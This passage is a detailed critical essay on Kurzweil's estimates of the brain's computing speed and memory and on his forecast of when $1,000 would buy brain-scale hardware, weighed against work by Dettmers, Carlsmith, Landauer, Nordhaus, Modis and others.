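- **Purkinje cells.** There are only about 100 million, but each has around 100,000 inputs and 1,000 dendrites. Their filter has 10 × 1,000 × 5 numbers.

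The five time steps are a rough choice. People need 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, and Dettmers translates this into 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

A rough reconstruction shows where the total comes from. Over five time steps, a Purkinje cell receives 500,000 input values. Applying a filter of 50,000 numbers at each value takes 2.5 × 10^10 multiplications, or 2.5 × 10^18 for all the Purkinje cells. The granule cells add about a ten-thousandth of that. Dettmers gives an average firing rate of 200 times a second. If the cells repeat the calculation at that rate and each multiplication comes with an addition, the total is 10^21 operations per second.

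On this reading, nearly the whole estimate comes from about 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which are in the cerebellum. At least a few people without a cerebellum seem able to think fairly well. Dettmers writes that the cerebrum, which includes the cortex, carries out almost all the important functions, though he believes it depends on the cerebellum for predictions and abstraction. The firing rate is as doubtful here as in Kurzweil's count, and a rate of 1 per second would reduce the total to about 5 × 10^18.

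His choice of method matters even more. Dettmers acknowledges that brain simulations model the flow of charge through dendrites with approximations that need much less computation and still reproduce the activity of real neurons accurately enough. He prefers convolution, the operation that applies the filters, because a network can learn useful filters from examples, while he sees no good way to make the usual simulations learn. That is a fair complaint about brain simulations, but it means 10^21 is an estimate for one particular way of modeling neurons. The Texas simulation of the cerebellum ran on about 10^8 cps in total and included 20 Purkinje cells. Even if those cells had used all of it, each would have needed only 5 million cps, while Dettmers's total implies 10^13 per cell.

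Dettmers calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that change a neuron's behaviour, the shape of the dendritic tree, non-neuronal cells, and signals that travel backwards from the cell body. This would make it a lower bound for a complete model of the tissue, but not for a program that does what the brain does, unless that program also has to reproduce these processes or do as much computation in their place.

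Physics gives another reason to doubt that the brain performs 10^21 floating-point operations per second. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Each floating-point operation involves many bits, so a brain performing 10^21 of them per second would have to work close to this limit. Yet in 1998 Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy. Carlsmith finds such arguments persuasive but not conclusive, and a digital computer could still need many operations to imitate one physical event.

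Dettmers's 2015 post put running the brain's algorithms out of reach for this century. He later suggested, in a comment mentioned in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, that it might be beyond any classical computer. That reply to his post, which appeared after Carlsmith's report, treats the question as open. Today's most brain-like algorithms do seem to need a lot of compute to scale up, but nobody has yet made an industrial effort to make them more efficient.

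Neuroscientists can't currently settle the dispute. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who models single cells, told Carlsmith that there is no reliable way to measure how a neuron transforms its inputs into an output, because experimenters cannot control or record all its synapses at once. The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on such a simulation, said no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

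This failure could mean that neurons are very complicated, or only that a wiring map leaves out the strengths of the connections and much else. Experts' conclusions seem to depend on whether they start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, or start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before they leave anything out. In an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation, participants favoured a level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants affected the result.

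### Function without the biophysics

Kurzweil replies that a functional simulation does not need this detail. In chapter 3 he adds that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive rather than processing information. If so, a simulation could omit many of the details on Dettmers's list.

Dettmers says that Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 200. Kurzweil did this in his 1999 book, but in 2005 he based the 10^16 on programs for brain regions and allowed for dendrites in his upper bound of 10^19. Complex dendrites therefore directly challenge the upper bound, which would have to rise a hundredfold to match Dettmers's estimate. They challenge the 10^16 only if the programs for the retina, hearing and the cerebellum miss something that dendrites contribute.

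The reply is weaker for dendritic spikes than for the chemistry of survival. If the spikes help people recognise objects from different angles, they are part of the processing, and a program has to get the same result somehow. Dettmers considers an analogy with flight, which he associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A bird's flight is extremely complicated, while the airflow around an aircraft's wing is fairly simple to describe, and aircraft fly better. He sees some truth in this and asks how much of the biological detail can be left out.

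Dettmers thinks an estimate of the brain's computing power should stay close to the biology. He argues that the brain uses so much energy that evolution must have optimised it heavily, and that it is naive to expect programmers who don't understand it to do the same work with much less. Programs that beat people at labelling pictures don't impress him, because naming objects is a small part of what human vision does. For example, people can look at an unfamiliar plant and judge its age and how much water it needs.

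The point about labels is good, but the argument from evolution proves less than he thinks. On LessWrong, *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* objects that the brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal. Evolution saved energy and space, and a design that is efficient in living tissue may be very inefficient to copy on a computer. Kurzweil gives an example in chapter 3: a single transistor can multiply two analog values, while a digital circuit needs thousands. He admits that digital computers lose several orders of magnitude of efficiency when they emulate analog processes. That is a reason to expect a faithful copy to need a lot of computation, and to look for a program that works differently.

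### Pattern recognisers and a lower figure

Kurzweil later made another functional estimate, for the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that he considers the seat of hierarchical thinking. In *How to Make a Mind*, an article from his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) describes the neocortex as about 300 million pattern recognisers. Each responds to a particular arrangement of elements, and its output can be an element of a larger pattern.

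The book's arithmetic, which Carlsmith quotes, starts with 3,000 calculations for one cycle of one recogniser. At 100 cycles per second, each recogniser needs 300,000 calculations per second, so 300 million recognisers need 9 × 10^13, or about 10^14. That is a hundredth of Kurzweil's 2005 figure for the brain, but within the range of 10^14 to 10^16 that he called likely to be sufficient at the time.

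The new estimate has an advantage over those from 2005 because it deals directly with the neocortex, the part of the brain that matters most for thought. But it depends heavily on Kurzweil's theory of how the neocortex works. If 300 million recognisers share 240 trillion synapses, each has about 800,000, so 3,000 calculations per recogniser per cycle is about one for every 270 synapses. A program that does so few calculations has to reproduce what a whole group of neurons does without simulating most of the connections inside it. That may be possible, but nobody had written a program for the whole neocortex that could confirm the number. The estimate also leaves out the cerebellum and everything else outside the neocortex.

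Kurzweil still describes the speed of neurons much as he did in the 1990s. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he says human neural processing runs at several hundred cycles per second. That is reasonable for how fast a neuron can fire, but it would be wrong as the average rate in an estimate based on synapse count.

### Where 10^16 falls in Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts before settling on his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The range covers the signals between neurons and the changes involved in learning, and he argues that the brain's other kinds of signalling would not add much. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

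Kurzweil's 10^16 is in the upper half of this range, a factor of ten below the top, and is ten times the amount that Carlsmith considers probably sufficient. It is also more generous than Kurzweil's own synapse count made it look. With 2.4 × 10^14 signals per second across the brain, 10^16 cps allows about 40 calculations for each signal, and the top of the range allows about 400. The old rate of 200 signals per second per synapse would have allowed less than one.

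Carlsmith cautions that he is not a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. Some evidence points above his range and some below it, and he finds the reasons for lower numbers stronger. He also warns that the published synapse counts all use the same basic approach, so if that approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

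## The memory figure of 10^13 bits

A machine that does the work of a brain also needs room for what the brain knows. In chapter 3 Kurzweil puts this at 10^13 bits. A bit is a single binary digit, 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte, so 10^13 bits come to 1.25 terabytes. He doesn't scale this figure up from brain tissue, as he does for speed. He estimates how much a person knows:

1. An expert masters about 10^5 "chunks" of knowledge in a field. A chunk can be a pattern, such as a face, or a specific piece of knowledge.
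2. If this professional knowledge is 1% of everything the person knows, the total is 10^7 chunks.
3. At 10^6 bits per chunk, 10^7 chunks take 10^13 bits.

Kurzweil supports the 10^5 with three examples. A world-class chess master knows about 100,000 board positions, Shakespeare used 29,000 words in close to 100,000 senses, and the builders of medical expert systems found that a specialist masters about 100,000 concepts. The other two inputs are his own estimates. He writes that professional knowledge may be "as little as 1 percent" of the total, and he bases the 10^6 bits on his experience designing expert systems and pattern recognition software.

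### What chess masters know

The chess number appears to come from research on why strong players can look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild most of it from memory. Psychologists proposed that the players recognise familiar groups of pieces. In 1973 Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that imitated this kind of recall. According to Gobet's *Chunks*, they combined simulations with mathematical extrapolation to estimate how many groups a master must have learnt. They arrived at a range of 10,000 to 100,000, which later writers usually give as 50,000.

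The psychologist Dennis Holding thought even 50,000 patterns was too high. If players store a pattern once and recognise it in either colour, the number halves, and it falls further if they recognise the pattern when it moves to another part of the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this idea with mirror images. Reflecting a position keeps the relations between its pieces but puts them on different squares, so if the strongest form of Holding's view is right, recall should not suffer.

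Gobet and Simon first tried this on a program that had learnt up to 70,000 patterns from grandmaster games. On average it recalled about 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% when left and right were swapped. They then tested 25 human players, whose recall also fell. They concluded that a chunk is a particular pattern in a particular place, and that the usual estimate of 50,000 chunks stands.

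Kurzweil's 100,000 is at the top of the original range, which hardly matters in an estimate to the nearest factor of ten. He is less accurate in describing a chunk as a whole board position, because in the original research a chunk was a small group of pieces.

### A million bits for each chunk

One common chunk in Gobet and Simon's program is a castled king with three pawns in front of it and a knight nearby. With 12 kinds of chess piece, counting both colours, and 64 squares, specifying a piece and its square takes about 10 bits, so all five pieces take about 50. Even a full board takes fewer than 240 bits. Kurzweil allows a million bits for each chunk, enough for roughly 20,000 words of plain text.

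A chess master knows more about a pattern than where the pieces stand, including what it threatens and which moves it suggests. A program that recognises a face has to cope with changes of angle and lighting, so a face takes more storage than a chess pattern. A million bits may therefore have been realistic for the systems Kurzweil built. But the figure comes from one engineer's software, and other software could need far less.

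Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated the capacity of human memory in 1986 without assuming any size for a chunk. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material, to correct for lucky or intelligent guesses. Landauer converted what people remembered into bits and divided by the time they had spent learning it.

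Landauer's answer was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits (a few hundred megabytes), which is roughly a ten-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure. At that rate, a person would need almost six days without sleep to learn one of Kurzweil's chunks, and about 160,000 years to learn all 10^7. If people do know 10^7 chunks, Landauer's total allows about 100 bits for each, not far from the 50 bits of the chess pattern.

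Landauer's number is probably too low for a machine that has to do everything a person does. Merkle points out that it leaves out working memory and skills such as riding a bicycle. The two bits per second also don't include what people already knew before the tests, such as the language a sentence was written in. Landauer (1988) stressed the limit in the title of a follow-up article, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

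### The lower estimate of 2012

Kurzweil later lowered his figure considerably. In chapter 8 of *How to Create a Mind* he calculates the memory needed by the 300 million pattern recognisers that he believes make up the neocortex. A recogniser mostly needs to store links to other recognisers. The recogniser for the word "apple", for example, links to the recognisers for its letters and doesn't describe the letters again.

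Storing one link takes about 30 bits, or four bytes, because it must identify one recogniser among 300 million. Kurzweil assumes that each recogniser has eight incoming links, each with an extra byte for its strength, and eight links down to lower levels. That makes 72 bytes per recogniser and about 20 billion bytes (1.7 × 10^11 bits) in all. He says that ordinary computers could already exceed this.

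The total is about a sixtieth of the 2005 figure, although the number of items is 30 times larger, because the size of an item falls from a million bits to 576. The assumption of 1% has also changed. Kurzweil now supposes that the brain stores each pattern about 100 times, so an expert's 100,000 chunks occupy 10 million recognisers, about 3% of the 300 million. In the same chapter he says that his new estimate of the brain's speed agrees with the one from 2005, but he makes no such comparison for memory. Both 2012 estimates depend on his theory of the neocortex and leave out the rest of the brain.

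### Counting connections instead

Chapter 3 of the 2005 book also gives a much higher figure, 10^18 bits, for a program that records every connection between neurons. Kurzweil assumes 10^14 connections and allows 10^4 bits for each, to cover the wiring and the concentrations of chemicals at the synapse. His 1999 book used the same number of connections but only ten bits for each, for a total of about 10^15 bits.

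The two figures from 2005 are five orders of magnitude apart because the lower one is for what a person knows and the higher one is for the physical state of the tissue that holds the knowledge. The lower figure, 10^13 bits, is a tenth of a bit per connection, and a functional simulation would keep one bit for every 100,000 in the detailed copy. That is possible if the brain stores its knowledge very wastefully, or if most of the detail makes no difference to behaviour, but nobody has shown which details a program can drop. The gap is also a hundred times wider than the one between Kurzweil's two figures for speed.

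Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how finely the brain adjusts a synapse. They used electron microscope images from three adult rats to reconstruct tissue from the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Then they looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals and been exposed to the same activity on the receiving side. If experience sets their strength, they should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

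The researchers used synapse size to estimate strength because the two are closely correlated. In 17 pairs of synapses, the sizes typically varied by only about 8% around their average, while the largest synapses in the tissue were 60 times the size of the smallest. An observer could distinguish about 26 sizes within that range with 69% accuracy. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

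At 4.7 bits each, the 240 trillion synapses in Sarpeshkar's count would hold about 1.1 × 10^15 bits, very close to Kurzweil's figure from 1999. His later figure of 10^4 bits per connection is about 2,000 times the measured 4.7 bits. Wiring explains part of the difference, but identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes only 37 bits, so strength and wiring together need about 42. The rest would have to describe the synapse's chemistry or shape. How much of this to record is a choice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) presents three models of a synapse. The simplest lists only what is connected, and the most detailed adds positions and sizes.

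Seventeen pairs from one region of the rat brain are a small sample, and Bartol and colleagues present 4.7 bits as a minimum. The figure also measures capacity and gives little indication of how much of that capacity holds knowledge. Merkle objects to all estimates from synapse counts on the same grounds, arguing that the brain is highly redundant and that the existence of a synapse doesn't prove that it adds to memory.

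In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's memory at 10^20 bits by assuming that it keeps every signal it receives. Kurzweil objected in 2012 that people remember only a small fraction of their experience, and store it as high-level patterns. This is also a good reason not to read his own figure of 10^18 as the amount a person knows.

### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil used 10^13 bits in his forecast. He projected from the semiconductor industry's road map that $1,000 would buy this much RAM, a computer's fast working memory, by around 2018, two years before he expected the same money to buy enough computing speed. This works out to $0.80 per gigabyte.

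The actual price was about ten times higher. According to Agentic Sciences' *Memory Price Index*, mainstream memory cost about $8 per gigabyte at its peak in 2017 and 2018, so $1,000 bought 125 gigabytes, or 10^12 bits. Prices fell again in 2019, but even in September 2025, when a 64-gigabyte kit cost $240, 10^13 bits (1.25 terabytes) would have cost about $4,700 at that rate.

Since then memory has become much more expensive. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) report in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that the same 64-gigabyte kits rose to between $1,300 and $1,400 within a year. Pritchard (2026) reports in *RAM Prices in 2027* that a 32-gigabyte kit cost about $675 on average in the United States in late November 2026, and that the price was still rising. At that price, about $21 per gigabyte, $1,000 buys about 47 gigabytes, less than half as much as in 2018 and about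 a twenty-sixth of what Kurzweil projected. The cause is demand from AI data centres. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge* reports that the industry's revenue from this type of memory was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, while shipments grew only about 4%.

The forecast had already failed in 2018, before the shortage. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* traces the price of RAM back to 1957. In the longer of its two datasets, the price fell by about 36% a year on average, or tenfold every five years, but from 2010 it fell by only 15% a year. After eight years of this slower decline, the price in 2018 was almost exactly ten times what it would have been at the 36% rate, which matches the size of Kurzweil's error. He had extended a half-century trend that weakened about five years after he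 published.

The slower trend also makes the choice of memory figure more important. If a functional simulation turned out to need the full 10^18 bits, memory would have to become 100,000 times cheaper to make up the difference. This would take about 25 years at the old rate and 70 at the rate since 2010. At the price of November 2026, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Bits | Cost as RAM |
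|---|---|---|
| Landauer (1986), what people remember | just over 10^9 | under $10 |
| Kurzweil (2012), pattern recognisers | 1.7 × 10^11 | $450 |
| Kurzweil (2005), chunks of knowledge | 10^13 | $26,000 |
| Kurzweil (1999), connections | 10^15 | $2.6 million |
| Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits for 240 trillion synapses | 1.1 × 10^15 | $3 million |
| Kurzweil (2005), connections in detail | 10^18 | $2.6 billion |

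$1,000 therefore buys enough memory for his 2012 estimate, even at today's prices. It also buys 10^13 bits on a solid-state drive, which keeps data in slower memory chips. Burke and colleagues paid $390 for a four-terabyte drive in 2024, and the same model cost $1,100 in September 2026. A drive could work for a program that consults a large store of knowledge a little at a time. It would be much less suitable for simulating the brain as Kurzweil describes it in 2012, with all 300 million recognisers working at once, because the program would have to read most of its memory many times a second.

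## The hardware curve and the date of a $1,000 brain

Kurzweil's date for computing speed comes from a much longer record than his date for memory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, from the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, but Kurzweil's points bend upwards. By his reading, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. He calls this a double exponential, meaning exponential growth whose rate grows exponentially.

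The 49 machines use five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and computing power to keep growing afterward.

He bases this confidence on the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to evolutionary processes in general. Each generation helps build the next, and better results attract more money and effort, which raises the growth rate. Any single technology slows down as it nears its limits, and then another replaces it.

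### Computers that help to design computers

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this idea into equations. V is computing speed per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The simplest version has two assumptions:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

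Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and V grows at the same rate.

To make the rate itself rise, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, which gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The solution has one exponential inside another:

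W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative, because innovations in circuits, processors and algorithms multiply each other's effects. But the result is sensitive to the second assumption. If knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W^a, its growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. If a is larger than 1, W becomes infinite in a finite time, as the appendix shows. If a is smaller, W grows only as a power of time, which is far slower in the long run. With a = 0.5, for example, it grows roughly as the square of time. Kurzweil rejects the infinite case because matter and energy seem to be finite, and he chooses the double exponential because it matches his data.

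### The fitted formula

The curve that he fits to the twentieth-century machines is:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 1900 the power is zero, so the right-hand side is 6 − 11 = −5. In that year $1,000 bought 10^-5 calculations per second, or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The later dates follow in the same way:

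| Year | 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) | Times 6, minus 11 | What Kurzweil says is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.505 | 16.0 | One brain (10^16 cps) for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 5.347 | 21.1 | One brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 6.193 | 26.2 | Ten billion brains (10^26 cps) for $1,000 |

The arithmetic is correct. The formula's doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. Without this acceleration after 2005, the date of the $1,000 brain would move only from 2023 to 2025, but the date for ten billion brains would move from 2049 to about 2063.

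The formula does not fit the model that is supposed to explain it. In the model, the growth rate rises as fast as the resources N, but the formula has it rising by a factor of 3.4 per century, so N would have to grow by only 1.2% a year. Kurzweil puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which at that growth rate would mean roughly $300 billion in 1905. Economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) estimates that manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating machines between 1901 and 1910, or about 12,000 a year. The model would therefore imply spending of about $25 million per machine.

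Real spending on computing must have grown much faster than that, and by Kurzweil's equations this growth should have bent the curve far more sharply. The forecast therefore depends much more on the shape of the past data than on the theory.

### 2025, 2023 and 2020

Kurzweil gives three dates for the same $1,000 brain, including 2025, when the chart in chapter 3 reaches 10^16 cps, and 2023, when the formula in the appendix does. The difference between these two is small, since two years of growth at the formula's rate is only a factor of about five.

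He uses the third date, around 2020, in the rest of the forecast. In chapter 3 he justifies it with two ways to get more computation for the same money. The first is application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips designed for one type of calculation. He says they can give a thousandfold gain on very repetitive work, which would take about eight years off the 2025 date, and that much of the brain is repetitive enough. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one wiring pattern billions of times. The second is to use the spare capacity of computers on the Internet. He estimates that at least 99% of their capacity, and perhaps 99.9%, goes unused, so using it would give another factor of 100 to 1,000.

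Together, the two gains multiply to between 10^5 and 10^6, which would put the date well before 2020. A personal computer in 2005 ran at a little over 10^9 cps, so with these gains $1,000 would already have bought 10^14 to 10^15 cps. With one doubling a year, it would have bought a whole brain's worth of computing between about 2008 and 2012. If a thousandfold gain is worth eight years, moving the date from 2025 to 2020 takes a gain of only about 75. It was sensible to discount such large claims, but Kurzweil doesn't show how he calculated the discount. He had also predicted brain-scale personal computers "by around 2020" in a 2001 essay, so he seems more likely to have used the two gains to support an existing date than to derive it.

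The gain from idle computers is doubtful in principle, because the chart already counts every machine at full speed, whether or not its owner uses it. Someone who borrows a hundred idle computers is using hardware that a hundred other people paid for. This could make a brain-sized program cheap for one person, but it doesn't increase what $1,000 of hardware can do, and it stops working if everyone does it at once.

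Specialised chips do increase it, but Kurzweil may have already counted part of their effect. In 2001 he wrote that his data from 2000 onwards were based on the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, particularly on special electronics. The 2005 appendix has the same formula without this note. If the book's chart is also based on neural-network calculations, the thousandfold gain includes some of the same saving twice.

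The assumption would help explain a discrepancy between the formula and the book. For 2005, the formula gives about 5 × 10^10 cps per $1,000, dozens of times the speed Kurzweil gives for a personal computer in chapter 3. Without the hundredfold saving, the formula reaches 10^16 in about 2029.

### A longer record of prices

Forty-nine famous machines are a small sample, and a famous machine may be better value than a typical one, or much worse, so others have tried larger collections. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997, also by how much computing $1,000 would buy, and found the same upward bend. The time computing per dollar took to rise a thousandfold had fallen from 20 years to 10, so the doubling time had fallen from two years to one.

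Nordhaus went further back and used 253 devices. He measured how fast each could do standard tasks, starting with addition and ending with modern test programs, and set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1. He then estimated how quickly the cost of a calculation fell in each period, after inflation. His rates convert into the following doubling times for computing per dollar:

| Period | Nordhaus (years) | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
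|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 (formula from 1900) | over 100 | 3.1 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Nordhaus's figures support Kurzweil on the most important point, that computing became cheaper very quickly for sixty years, through several changes of technology. The trend had begun before Gordon Moore described his law in 1965. Nordhaus and Kurzweil also agree closely on the years just before the forecast.

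Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree about the shape of the curve. Nordhaus finds hardly any progress before a sharp break around 1944, when electronic computers arrived. Growth then slowed for decades, sped up in the mid-1980s and slowed a little again after 1995. Kurzweil's formula has computing per dollar improving about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, whereas Nordhaus puts the best machines before the war at only 10 to 100 times the speed of hand calculation. Nordhaus warns that his figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, but estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three, which is much too small to close the gap.

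*What Next?*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Jim Gray, also describes separate periods of growth rather than one smooth acceleration. In Gray's account, performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analysed six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, and rejected plain exponential growth in all six. This doesn't establish Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate itself keeps rising, because a series with one sudden jump in its growth rate, like the jump Nordhaus found, would also fail a test for plain exponential growth. A single jump gives no reason to expect further rises, and the paper itself questions whether the past trends are sustainable.

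The two shapes give dates for the $1,000 brain that are a few years apart. Going from 10^9 cps in 2005 to 10^16 in 2025 takes a doubling every ten months for twenty years, faster than in any period in Nordhaus's data. The date would be about 2027 at his rate for 1985–1995 and about 2031 at his rate for 1995–2006. These dates are slightly too late, because a personal computer in 2005 was somewhat faster than 10^9 cps.

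### Limits to growth

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who reviewed Kurzweil's book for a journal, thinks that the whole idea of extending an exponential is mistaken. In nature, he argues, growth that looks exponential turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the standard equation for such a curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

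Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth is slow at first because there is little to build on, and it slows again near the ceiling because there is little room left. Long before the midpoint, the curve looks just like an exponential. By the time the two differ by 15%, the curve has already reached 13% of its ceiling.

Modis uses this to estimate how much growth remains. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" where exponential growth seems to turn steeply upwards. Modis replies that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent turning point moves with the scale of the chart. He takes the word to mean the time when growth begins to affect society seriously. In his examples, which include American oil production and world population, this happens at 7 to 13% of the ceiling. That leaves at most a 14-fold increase still to come, whereas Kurzweil's forecast required another factor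 of almost ten million.

This estimate is weak because it assumes a technology can't matter much until it reaches about a tenth of its final level. Computers already mattered a great deal to banks, offices and armies in the 1980s, when, in Nordhaus's data, a calculation on a typical machine cost more than 300,000 times as much as it did in 2000–2006.

Kurzweil had already replied in 2001 that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit, as had happened at least four times in computing. He expected the next to be circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes, and thought the physical limits of computation would not matter in this century. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

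Kurzweil accepts that there is some final limit, so the disagreement is about how far away it is, and an S-curve gives little sign of its ceiling until it starts to bend. The earlier changes of technology are fair evidence that engineers would find a successor to the flat silicon chip, but poor evidence that it would arrive on time and improve even faster. Growth can also slow without any change of technology, as it did in the 1970s for reasons that Nordhaus could not identify. Another decade as slow as 1975–1985 would delay the $1,000 brain by about seven years.

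Modis has a stronger case when he complains about the missing margins of error, as he already did in *The Singularity Myth* (2005). Suppose that $1,000 bought a hundred times more computing in 1900 than the formula gives, which is possible if progress before the war was as slow as Nordhaus thinks. If the formula's value for 2000 and its constant of 11 stay the same, the date of the $1,000 brain moves from 2023 to 2030. A few uncertain prices from the age of mechanical calculators can therefore shift the date when $1,000 buys ten billion brains by 15 years, from 2049 to 2064.

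### Why $1,000?

A fixed sum is a good way to compare a census tabulator with a laptop, and $1,000 is roughly the price of a personal computer. After redrawing Kurzweil's data, Ka-Ping Yee pointed out in *progress in computational power* that the chart shows how much computing a modest sum buys, not the most that anyone could build. But the first human-level AI does not have to run on a computer that an ordinary person can afford, and a government or large company could buy brain-scale hardware many years earlier.

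Kurzweil knew this and made a separate forecast for supercomputers. In chapter 3 he expects them to reach 10^16 cps early in the 2010s, and notes that IBM's Blue Gene/L, then under construction, should reach 3.6 × 10^14. In 2001, when his brain figure was twice as high, he was more optimistic, expecting 10^15 from Blue Gene by 2005 and a brain-scale supercomputer by 2010. Nordhaus lists Blue Gene/L at 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s in November 2006, when it was the fastest computer. The record speed had grown by 87% a year since 1993 and at that rate would reach 10^16 in 2012, so the book's forecast continued the trend.

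Nordhaus's prices show how much the date depends on the budget. At the price of a Dell personal computer in 2004, 10^16 FLOP/s would have cost about $9 billion. If the price then halved every 1.1 years, as it did between 1995 and 2006, it would fall to $100 million in about 2011 and to $1,000 in about 2030. A project with $100 million to spend would have its hardware nearly twenty years before a person with $1,000. In practice the lead would be shorter, because a supercomputer needs fast connections between its processors and costs more per calculation. An IBM supercomputer in 2002 cost about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s, 34 times as much as the Dell.

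A low price threshold still has some merit, because writing or training the software takes many experiments. Thousands of researchers who each have a brain-scale machine can try more ideas than one team sharing a supercomputer. And when $1,000 buys enough computing to run a brain-like program, $100 million buys 100,000 times as much, which could go towards the far larger amount that training may take. But $1,000 only roughly marks when experiments become cheap. A $10,000 threshold would work just as well and, at Nordhaus's latest rate, would bring the date forward by almost four years.

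## What computing prices did after 2005, and what an error in the brain figure costs

In chapter 3, Kurzweil correctly predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in the autumn of 2011. RIKEN's *K computer Achieves Goal of 10 Petaflops* (2011) gives its speed as 10.51 petaflops, or 1.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s. TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, lists it in *November 2011* (2011) as the first machine to pass 10 petaflops. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system June 2011 to November 2011*, K stands for "kei", the Japanese word for ten quadrillion, or 10^16, which is also Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

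The K computer achieved this speed on Linpack, a standard test of solving large systems of linear equations. This was a measured speed, equal to 93.2% of the machine's theoretical maximum. In chapter 2 Kurzweil also mentions the end of the 2000s as the date for a brain-scale supercomputer, which was a year or two early. That is still a very good forecast for a machine 30 times faster than the one IBM was building as he wrote.

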